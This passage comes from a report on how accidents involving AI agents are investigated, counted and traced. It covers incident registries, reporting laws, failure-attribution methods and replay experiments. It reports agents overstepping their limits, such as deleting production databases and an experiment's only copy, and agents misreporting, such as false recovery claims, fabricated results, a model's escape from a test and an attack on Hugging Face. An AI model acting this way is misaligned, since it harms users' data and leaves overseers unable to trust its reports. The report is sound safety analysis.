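The threat of legal action could also discourage companies from disclosing accidents. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its accident, the attorneys general wrote to warn that it might have broken consumer-protection law. A company that kept a similar accident secret would have received no such letter. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed an escape from a test, KQED cautioned that other developers' silence did not mean they had none to report. A duty to report accidents would reduce the disadvantage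 of being honest about them. Keeping investigators separate from the authorities that punish companies, as aviation does, would reduce it further.

### What METR wants investigators to ask

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's own proposal, made in July before it had seen any of OpenAI's records. Companies would log every incident in which an agent acts against the intentions of its developers or users, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already collected 44 such incidents from several large developers.

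Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agent deceived people or cooperated with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for causes, including whether particular parts of the training had encouraged the behaviour. To do this, they would need to run the models involved and examine training data.

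The order makes sense, because an investigator who starts with the training data has nothing definite to look for.

In the OpenAI inquiry, METR covered only part of its own list. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done greater harm and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI addressed training in its own report, but nobody independent has checked its findings. Like METR's report, the proposal concentrates on the agent. It also needs equally detailed questions about the people who set the task, granted access and received the alerts.

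### Duties to report

So far the law requires companies to report some incidents, which is only the start of an investigation. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, but not near misses. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack.

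The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, with or without independent experts. No US authority has powers this broad under a law written for AI. But the Commission uses them as a regulator, to check compliance and systemic risk, and it can fine the company it is questioning, so staff will probably be more guarded with it than with an accident board.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks to prevent catastrophes such as incidents that kill more than 50 people (Fortune, 2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. KQED reported that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. Reports under SB 53 are not public, which KQED contrasts with California's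 rule requiring hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

Reporting schemes often separate safety from security, which may also cause them to miss such cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries but leaves out attacks on AI systems by outsiders, a reasonable limit for a study. The July attack, however, was both a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit either category and plans to bring its safety, security and alignment teams into one response process.

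### The bills before Congress

Several US bills would go further, but they were still proposals as of November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). That could limit the harm in an emergency but would not explain what caused it. The Indian Express also mentions the FRONTIER Act, part of the same push for independent oversight. One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures.

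Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act comes closest to the aviation model. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a board of five with subpoena power, no regulatory role and a duty to publish its findings. The board would examine technical, organisational and systemic factors, which would include the staff decisions missing from both August reports. It would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* adds that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (18 November 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would create a review board and add safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies.

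Markey's board would deal with major cyber incidents, particularly those that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident might not qualify, and those at PocketOS and the wholesaler almost certainly would not. Even a board with a wider remit would have to be selective, because office software is far more common than aircraft, and the NTSB leads or supports investigations of more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents.

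None of these laws and bills, as reported, guarantees an investigator a working copy of the model. A subpoena for documents would produce run records and emails, but investigators would need the model itself to run repeated tests. OpenAI had good safety reasons to lock the research model away in July, but this prevented the outside researchers from testing it. A rule on preserving evidence would have to let a company withdraw a dangerous model while keeping a secured copy for investigators.

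Firms that only use agents also have no right to such a copy or to the developer's logs, but they can try to negotiate for both before they buy. The wholesaler could ask its supplier to keep complete run records for six months, name the exact model version in each, and keep old versions available for testing for a fixed time after an update. The wholesaler should also store its own copy of the run records where the agent cannot change them.

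## What collections of incident reports show

Few accidents involving agents get an investigation like the one at OpenAI. Most result only in a news story, a security advisory or a customer's angry post. A registry turns such reports into records that people can search, compare and count. Searching the records is useful, but counts can mislead because the records cover only what somebody chose to publish.

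### From a news story to a coded record

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record had to have a source that the researchers could open and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads failed this test and are excluded from all the statistics.

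One event gets one record, whatever its size. A malware campaign with thousands of downloads therefore counts the same as one deleted database.

The coder then fills in a set of fields. Under the registry's rules, the PocketOS deletion would probably be classed as a "safety failure" with realised harm, where "safety failure" means that no attacker triggered it. Its autonomy level would be "semi-autonomous", like the Replit deletion's, because the agent sent a harmful command without approval while working on a task from its user. The coder enters "unknown" where the source doesn't support an answer, which is often the case for the facts an accident analyst most wants. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is unknown in every record. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in their 695 incidents.

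A separate field records who or what took the harmful step.

| Causal role | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only drew a response from the system | 2 | 0 |

The case at Meta, where staff followed an agent's advice, would belong in the third row. Bad advice that nobody follows rarely makes the news, so most published cases are ones in which somebody followed it. The 86% in that row therefore does not mean that following advice is more dangerous than letting an agent act.

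Other cases are hard to assign to a single role. At the wholesaler, the agent merged the suppliers but the finance manager approved the payment. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 records as debatable in this way. Depending on which role each of these records was given, between 27% and 42% of the "agent acted" records would involve realised harm.

One person made or settled all the initial labels. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the study did not measure agreement between independent coders. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

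### Harm that happened and harm that could happen

The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered it. The Copilot flaw EchoLeak, for example, counts only as demonstrated. This distinction matters a great deal when the records are sorted by how they became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
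| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly, usually to the vendor first | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realised harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field events in the first two rows (89%), but in 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations in the other two (2%). This is expected, because a researcher who reports a flaw has normally stopped before hurting anyone. One of the five exceptions was a demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

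Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involved realised harm. Harm was very common in one kind of record and very rare in the other, so the overall share depends mainly on how many of each the registry contains. If researchers publish more flaws next year, the share will fall even if agents do just as much damage.

Kumar and colleagues also report on the 336 records in which a generative system, such as an LLM agent, took the harmful step. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share is lower than the 38% partly because it excludes 44 records of physical machines without a generative model, 43 of which involved realised harm. Like the 38%, it can change with the choice of sources even if agents behave no differently. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest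 sources raises it to 40%.

The 24% figure is the share of published reports in the registry that describe harm that had already happened. A headline that "24% of agent incidents cause harm" would be accurate about the registry, but a company could not use it to learn how often its own agents' tasks end in harm.

### Why 8% against 54% does not show an effect of autonomy

The same 336 records support human approval less strongly than it first appears. Harm occurred in 8% of the records on approval-gated agents, which need a person's confirmation for an important step, and in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents, but most of this difference disappears when the records are divided by how they became public.

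| | Approval-gated | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Field events with realised harm | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosures and demonstrations with realised harm | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Approval-gated and autonomous agents have similar figures in each of the first two rows. The totals differ because researchers supplied 23 of the 25 records on approval-gated agents but fewer than half of those on autonomous agents.

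A standard correction is to recalculate each group's share as if it had the same mix of sources as the whole catalogue. Kumar and colleagues get 42% for assistants (which only respond to a user's requests), 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so harm no longer rises steadily with autonomy. These figures don't show that autonomy is harmless either, because the 41% depends on just three field events.

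There are few field events with approval-gated agents, perhaps because approval prevents accidents that would otherwise be reported. Accidents with these agents may also be described as human error and not recognised as AI incidents. The coding may contribute too, because Kumar and colleagues record how independently an agent was operating during the event, not what the product was designed for. If a user switches off the approval prompts and the agent then deletes something, the event is not counted as approval-gated.

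Fully autonomous agents were involved in 30 harmful field events, and approval-gated agents in two. Because nobody has counted how many tasks each kind of agent did, the difference could mean that a task is fifteen times as risky without approval, or that autonomous agents did fifteen times as many tasks.

### Three attempts to locate the fault

Other collections sort failures by the part of the system where they began, and they reach quite different answers.

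Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in live systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. They included only incidents that had a documented root cause and had affected users or alerted on-call staff. The most common source of failure, at 25%, was retrieval, the step that finds documents for a model to use in its answer.

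In one company, a scheduled job changed how the system indexed documents but not how it indexed questions. The search still returned documents, but most were irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Paul and Nandy call this silent degradation and found it in 51% of the incidents. Silent degradation took 4.2 days on average to notice, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. Journalists and security researchers seldom report these failures, so company records are particularly valuable for studying them.

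The study's company reports come from a small number of organisations, and outsiders cannot check them. One of the printed examples cannot be right. In it, a threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs and then failed an equality test, but both programming languages involved store those two values as the same number.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) collects 62 failures of agents in live use, more than half of them from the AI Incident Database. It assigns each failure to one of four layers: control of the single agent, interaction between agents, human oversight, and operations such as deployment and monitoring. In this classification, 84% of the failures were in the first layer.

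That result is due in large part to a coding rule that assigns an incident with several contributing layers to the earliest one that could have stopped it. Limits on an agent's tools belong to the first layer. The Kiro outage would probably count as a failure to control a single agent, since a narrower role would have prevented it, even though people set the role. Telukunta and colleagues had expected many more incidents in the interaction and oversight layers, and they acknowledge that the data did not support this.

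They put more weight on the other layers involved in each incident. When these layers are counted, 82% of the incidents involved more than one layer, with oversight implicated in 69% and operations in 79%. These figures are less reliable than they look. Language models did the initial coding, and the first author settled disagreements. One model's codings under two differently worded prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.83. Agreement with a model from another company was lower, at 0.643, mostly because the two models differed over which cases involved an agent. Settling those differences enlarged the collection from 50 incidents to 62. The two models hardly agreed on the additional layers. On average, both assigned only about 17% of the additional layers that either assigned to an incident.

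The largest collection is Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They gathered 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 popular open-source projects for building agents, using a language model to filter out items that were not bugs. They then drew a sample of 385 and coded it by hand, so the findings rest on the sample and not on all 13,602. It yielded 34 types of fault in four groups. The group for infrastructure, which includes installation problems and poor error handling, was the largest, with 155 faults. Reasoning and control had 86, context and memory 67, and tools 62. (These add up to 370, and the paper does not account for the other 15.)

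The most common root cause, at 28%, was mismatched data formats, for example when a model produces loosely structured text and the next program expects a strict form. Changes in outside software that an agent depends on were second, at 22%. The researchers asked 145 developers to judge the findings, and 84% said they covered the faults they had met. Some developers wanted more on coordination between agents and on output that is well formed but wrong.

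Most of these faults are ordinary software bugs that harmed nobody. One, a package that won't install on Windows, is in the sample because someone reported and fixed the problem. A few would interest an accident analyst, such as an agent that could not be stopped and a database tool that hid errors during a deletion.

| Collection | Model and its information | Tools and surrounding software | Coordination | People and organisation |
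|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy: 150 incidents | Retrieval 25%, generation 21% | Tools 19%, mismatches between components 16% | 19% | Out of scope |
| Telukunta and colleagues: 62 incidents, by earliest layer | Control of the single agent 84% | Included in the 84% where the agent's access was at fault | Interaction between agents 11% | Oversight 3%, operations 2% |
| Shah and colleagues: 370 classified faults | Reasoning and control 23%, context and memory 18% | Infrastructure 42%, tools 17% | Spread over the other groups | Not covered |

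Averaging these rows or asking which is right would be a mistake, because the collections cover different kinds of incident. Telukunta and colleagues could include the PocketOS deletion, probably in the category for control of the single agent. Paul and Nandy would probably exclude it because it involved only one AI component. Shah and colleagues could not have found it, because they looked for bugs in the code of open-source projects, and a token with too much power is not a bug in any of them. The Software Engineering Institute's 100 cases differ again, as they mostly concern vehicles and decision systems.

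The table's small figures for people and organisations are also weak evidence that these causes matter less than technical ones, because the figures largely reflect where the researchers looked. Two of the studies did not look for organisational failures, and the third relied on public accounts, which seldom mention staffing, deadlines or who granted an agent its access.

Paul and Nandy's company reports and Shah and colleagues' bug reports both contain many failures in which each component did its own job but passed on something the next could not use properly. Shah and colleagues' study is the better evidence for this pattern, because Paul and Nandy set out to classify failures by the boundary between components.

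### Finding what the tests leave out

A collection of incident reports can establish that a mechanism has occurred, which is enough to make it worth testing even if it is rare. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases for testing agents. Every case in the benchmark is a prompt injection and so involves an attacker. The cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve kinds of product: coding agents, browser agents and office assistants.

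The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete a database while trying to fix a login error. To test for such accidents, a tester would leave out the attacker and vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery. The wholesaler could give its agent two supplier records with similar names and see whether it merges them, first with a login that permits merging and then with one that doesn't.

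An organisation can choose which tests to run first by asking which of the recorded mechanisms could occur in its own set-up and how much damage each would do. This is better than going by the number of records, because ninety-two records might reflect a common danger or a few months when incidents were well publicised.

### What NASA does with two million reports

Aviation has a much larger collection with many of the same limits. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the collection to December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

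NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report voluntarily and in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, pays for the system but does not run it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will normally not fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. Two analysts screen each report, and reports of the same event become one record. An analyst may phone the reporter for details before removing all names.

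The system has received over 2.3 million reports, but NASA warns against using them to work out how common a problem is. The introduction to NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 reports about drones, gives the example of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. Several thousand such reports arrive each year, and they may represent more than half of all cases or only a small fraction. One area may also seem to have more near-collisions than another simply because its pilots know the reporting system better. The public database is a further selection, containing fewer than 20% of the reports according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

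NASA does claim that the number of reports is a minimum. If 881 crews report leaving their track, at least 881 such events took place. Even a minimum is less certain for a registry built on press reports. NASA does not verify its reports either, but they come from people who were involved or saw the event. A news story may repeat an anonymous claim that later proves wrong, as seems to have happened with the Swedish television series. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their quotations, which prove that a source made a claim but not that every detail is true.

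The FAA advises against using the reports for distributions or trends but considers them very effective for finding hazards and the precursors of accidents. Much of that value comes from the reporters' own words. In October 2025, a hobbyist in the drone set flew over a restricted area. The pilot reported that the usual app for checking restrictions had closed down, its link to the regulator's website led to an error page, and the aviation chart consulted instead did not mark the area. A count would list only an airspace violation, which might suggest carelessness, and would leave out the broken link, which can be repaired.

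NASA reports that after one alert from its incident reporting system, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. Repairs of this size are typical for the system. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and it didn't need to know how often a problem occurred to issue any of them.

A similar system for agents would collect warnings like the Railway customer's about backups. However, staff may not know what an agent did, and in silent failures nobody notices for days. This is less of a problem in aviation, where a pilot usually knows that the aircraft left its altitude. A system for agents would therefore need to combine staff reports with the agents' run records.

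Unlike NASA and the public registries, an organisation knows how many tasks its own agents have carried out, so it can also estimate how often they make mistakes. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 2,000 invoices in a year and wrongly merges suppliers three times, with two of the mistakes caught before payment. (The figures are invented.) That is 1.5 wrong merges per 1,000 invoices, one in three of which got past the finance manager's approval. Three cases are too few for a precise rate, but the organisation can improve the estimate as it records more, provided that somebody also checks a sample of the invoices that nobody complained about.

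## Finding the failed step in an agent's run records

When a firm learns that an agent's run went wrong, someone has to find the step that failed, and the obvious place to look is the run record. According to Huo and colleagues, the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of them unrelated to the failure.

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

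### A mistake that surfaces three steps later

Suppose the wholesaler's agent receives an invoice from Hartley Tiling. Its run record, which is invented, has six steps.

| Step | Reasoning text | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the new invoice | Opens the email | 40 boxes of tiles, order 4417 |
| 2 | Find the matching order | Looks up order 4471 | Hartley Tiling, 25 boxes, not yet delivered |
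| 3 | Check the supplier | Looks up the bank details | They match the invoice |
| 4 | Check that the goods arrived | Opens the delivery note | 40 boxes received |
| 5 | Enter the invoice | Enters 40 boxes against order 4471 | Error: quantity exceeds order |
| 6 | The order must be out of date | Changes order 4471 to 40 boxes and enters the invoice again | Accepted; amended order sent to supplier |

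Hartley Tiling later delivers 15 boxes that nobody wanted. The error message comes at step 5, but the agent had already swapped two digits at step 2. If it had looked up order 4417, the quantities would have matched and the invoice would have gone through, so step 2 is the decisive step.

Correcting step 6 would also have prevented the loss, since the agent could have gone back to the invoice when it got the error. An accident analyst should therefore keep both steps as contributing factors. Step 6 may lead to the better repair, because misread numbers are hard to eliminate but the wholesaler can easily stop the agent from amending orders.

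Later errors caused by the failed step tend to distract whoever is searching for it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 took an agent to an irrelevant web page, and it spent the later steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately may pick one of these recovery attempts as the failed step, because they look worse than the click.

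In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most were symptoms of earlier errors in reasoning or planning.

Failure attribution normally starts from runs that someone has marked as failed, so it can miss harmful runs that were scored as successes. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, and the automatic test scored the run as solved. A firm should therefore also examine successful runs that deleted or overwrote something.

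### The first datasets

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts 14 types of failure into three categories: system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the work. Agreement on the labels is high (kappa of 0.88), but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this score comes from three people labelling only 15 run records, and that a language model labelled the full dataset of 1,642. MAST also identifies only the type of failure, not the step where it occurred.

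The Who&When dataset, from the same year, does mark the failed step in each run, along with the agent responsible. People labelled 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated agent systems and 58 from hand-built ones. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

### Accuracy in 2026

Current models do much better on the same data. Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave five recent models run records from Who&When and simply asked for the failed step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The models found it in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The long-run percentages appear to come from a sample of only 28 runs, so one run moves a score by almost four points. Specialised methods built on older or smaller models do about as well. *FALAT* (2026), which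 traces how steps depend on one another, reached 46% on short runs and 29% on long ones.

The failed step is harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the one that caused the failure. The paper also proposes a method that retrieves suspicious steps and compares each with the instruction the agent had received, to tell whether the agent made the mistake or inherited it. This method was nearly twice as accurate as the best earlier one.

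| Test | Average length | Exact step found, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 9 steps | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-built | 29 steps | 39% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software engineering | 28 steps | 27% (best general-purpose model) |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 33 steps | 32% (best general-purpose model) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 steps | 24% (13% with the best earlier method) |

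The rows are only roughly comparable. Rahman and colleagues' figures are for general-purpose models that newer ones have replaced, and a much smaller model they trained for the task did better. Zhang and colleagues' full test used a small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two best results on Who&When also come from different models.

Artificial failures can be much easier to trace than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the dataset's single-agent runs because existing methods already find the failed step in nearly all of them. An inserted error probably stands out because the steps before it are correct. A firm choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore ask whether the maker tested it on natural failures.

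People also disagree about the decisive step. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same record, they chose the same step in 40% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38%. Experts then settled the disagreements. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed considerably more (kappa 0.73), perhaps because the runs they read were shorter. A tool that disagrees with the official label may therefore have found another defensible answer.

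### AgentRx: checking each step against constraints

A model that reads a whole record and names a step gives an analyst little to check. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, divide the work into smaller checks that leave evidence behind. Their method looks for the first failure from which the agent does not recover, and it works as follows:

1. Software converts the run record into a common format.
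2. A language model derives constraints that a correct run should meet. Some come from the tools' specifications and the organisation's written policy, if there is one. Others come from the task and the steps so far. After step 1 of the invented record, one such constraint would be that the agent must look up the order named on the invoice.
3. The model adds a condition to each constraint stating when it applies. This one applies only when the agent calls the order tool.
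4. The system tests every step against the constraints that apply. Ordinary code compares numbers and formats, while a language model judges less exact matters. Each violation goes into a log with the evidence for it.
5. Another call to a model, acting as judge, uses the run record, the log and a checklist of nine failure types to choose a step and a type. The judge may disregard a violation if the context explains it.

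For the invoice, the log would probably contain the wrong order number at step 2 and the excess quantity at step 5. The judge should choose step 2, because the wrong order explains the mismatch in quantity. An analyst who doubts this can compare the two order numbers in a few seconds.

Barke and colleagues tested the method on 170 failed runs.

| Source of the runs | Median length | Same model without AgentRx | AgentRx |
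|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 steps | 30% | 43% |
| Diagnosis of cloud service incidents | 3 steps | 80% | 83% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 steps | 33% | 36% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 steps | 52% | 62% |

These gains are useful but smaller than the paper's headline average improvement of 75%, which comes from comparing AgentRx with an older method. The table also shows only the best of several configurations for each source, which for the cloud incidents was the checklist without the log of violations.

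The log can also lead the judge to the wrong step. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around the file. AgentRx selected step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent, rather than the mistaken assumption, because the violation at step 51 was real and easy to detect.

Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, while a cheaper version of AgentRx cost about 18 cents. That is a large saving for a firm with thousands of failed runs. After a single serious accident, an analyst usually has time to read the whole record, and would do better to use the tool to check that reading.

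### Summarising behaviour before judging it

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentScope. The system turns an agent's run record into a structured description of what the agent was doing, called a behavioural abstraction, and then checks that description for ten types of failure.

| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent uses the wrong information, ignores an instruction, lacks something essential or overlooks something it has already seen |
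| Control flow | It continues after the task is complete, stops too early or repeats steps for no reason |
| Action | It does something that contradicts its reasoning, calls a tool incorrectly or meets an error while the tool is running |

AgentScope first builds a graph that records each step's purpose, reasoning, action, output and any sign of missing information, and links steps that depend on each other. It then runs a separate check for each type of failure. In one check, for example, a model judges only whether an action fits the purpose stated just before it. AgentScope keeps every candidate failure and its evidence until the last stage, when a model chooses the one whose effects best explain the bad outcome.

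AgentScope's last stage can select a different step from the one AgentRx selects. In the invoice example, it might select step 6, because changing the order did the damage. Both answers would be reasonable, and the wholesaler would want to know about both. AgentScope stores all the candidates, so an analyst can read them all and treat the final choice as a suggestion.

Bi and colleagues built a test set of 303 runs by inserting failures into successful runs. AgentScope found the exact step that failed in 28% to 35% of them, depending on the model and on whether it received the correct solution to the task. Simple prompting found the step in at most 18%. AgentScope identified the type of failure in 42% to 46% of runs, though an answer counted as correct if any type it listed was right.

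This test favours the system, because Bi and colleagues inserted the same ten types of failure that it checks for. On Who&When, the system generally beat simple prompting with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not with the newer GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.1 it found the exact step in about 25% of the short runs and 22% of the long ones, close to the results of the best simple prompt. Bi and colleagues attribute this result partly to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake rather than the most damaging one.

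The paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 78% for the short runs. The 78% figure includes answers up to three steps away from the labelled step, and these runs have only nine steps on average. In a nine-step run, guessing the middle step would count as correct for seven of the nine possible positions of the labelled step.

### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A direct way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step and see whether the agent then succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office for an online shop. A model reads the record of a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The software restores the office to its state just before that action, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then another five times with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes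 succeeds on a second try without any correction. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed to send a customer a correct email about compensation. Several models proposed a corrected email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five after the original action, for a score of 80 points (100% − 20%). Two models instead had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which led to success in three of five continuations, compared with none after the original action. Corrections at either step helped, so a test that accepted only one of them would have marked the other diagnosis wrong.

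On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that always naming the last step would be correct 67% to 96% of the time on some existing tests that use labels, so a high score on such a test can be weak evidence that a method finds the failed step.

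Replay requires a resettable copy of the agent's environment, which few firms will have for their accounting system or cloud provider. It also identifies a step where a correction works, which may come later than the original mistake.

### The agent's own explanation

An analyst can also ask the agent what happened. The agent at PocketOS wrote a "confession" after deleting the database, and Replit's agent admitted deleting data but gave false information about recovering it. Both statements are best treated as testimony, which can help an analyst decide where to look but needs support from other evidence.

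Reasoning text that a model writes before an action is more useful than an explanation it writes afterwards. The earlier text was in the model's input when it generated the action, so it could have influenced what the model did, though it may leave out whatever mattered most. The model produces a later explanation from the conversation so far, including the analyst's question, so that explanation is another attempt at failure attribution. There is no reason to assume it will be much more accurate than the attempts described above.

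Zheng and colleagues found that a model's written answer can omit information present in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to pick out the failed step from these activations. On short runs, a probe on one small Qwen model found the step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Some of the gap may exist because only the probe was trained on labelled examples. The models were also reading other agents' records, so this is only indirect evidence about agents explaining their own failures.

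An agent may also be unaware of its mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that agents never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of runs, and an honest summary of such a run would leave it out. Some agents also fabricated results they were supposed to compute. The final message can therefore be wrong whether or not the reasoning text shows any sign of deception.

Explanations can also change from one request to the next. When Canale and Soulis gave one model the same 62 failures twice with the same prompt, it chose the same step both times in 74% of them. An analyst should ask several times and record the wording of each question. "Describe what happened at step 6" is better than "Why did you break the rule?", which invites a confession even if no rule covered the action.

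Investigators can use logs to settle which commands an agent sent, but the agent's explanation of why it sent them is only a hypothesis. The PocketOS agent said it had expected to affect only staging. That claim would be more credible if the agent's reasoning text from before the deletion also mentioned staging, and less credible if an earlier result had identified the volume as production.

### What a run record leaves out

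Methods that use a run record tend to find causes among the agent's steps, because those are what the record covers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the responsible party must be one of the roles that appear in the record. An IT administrator who granted the agent's access but did nothing during the run can never be the answer.

A faulty task can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues blame the instruction rather than the agent if the instruction already contained the error. That works only when the record includes the instruction. If a manager told the clerk by phone to "get everything from Hartley entered today", the record begins with whatever the clerk typed. Barke and colleagues attributed a third of the failures in the retail runs to incomplete instructions. A language model played the customer in those runs, so the figure is weak evidence about real staff, but an error in the instructions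 may still come before the agent's first mistake.

In the invoice case, step 6 shows that the agent's login allowed it to amend orders, but not who granted that access or whether anyone was checking the changes. Perhaps the purchasing manager received a daily list of amended orders and stopped reading it when it grew to sixty lines, or the clerk believed that the agent could only read orders. Even an approval in the record would show only a name and a time, not whether the person had looked at the order or how many other orders were waiting.

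The analyst has to get these facts from permission settings, emails and interviews, and can use the run record to decide what to ask. After reading step 6, for example, the analyst can ask the administrator when the agent gained the right to amend orders, and ask the purchasing manager what that day's list looked like.

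## Rebuilding reported accidents as controlled experiments

A run record covers a single run, so it cannot show whether the agent would have acted differently under other conditions. To find out, someone has to change one condition and rerun the task. After its agent deleted a customer's production database, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, on the assumption that sharing a database had contributed to the loss. Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested that assumption. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported accident offline and adds a matched control, a copy that lacks only the blamed hazard. Agents then attempt the same task in both.

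### An incident report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues break an incident report down into five parts. For Replit these are:

- **Task:** fix a broken search in a demo application.
- **Environment:** a code repository under a code freeze.
- **Hazard:** the software tests use the production database.
- **Action:** the agent runs the tests.
- **Harm:** the production records disappear.

Read this way, the report makes a causal claim, that an agent causes the harm more often with the hazard present than without it. For a given model, the size of the effect is

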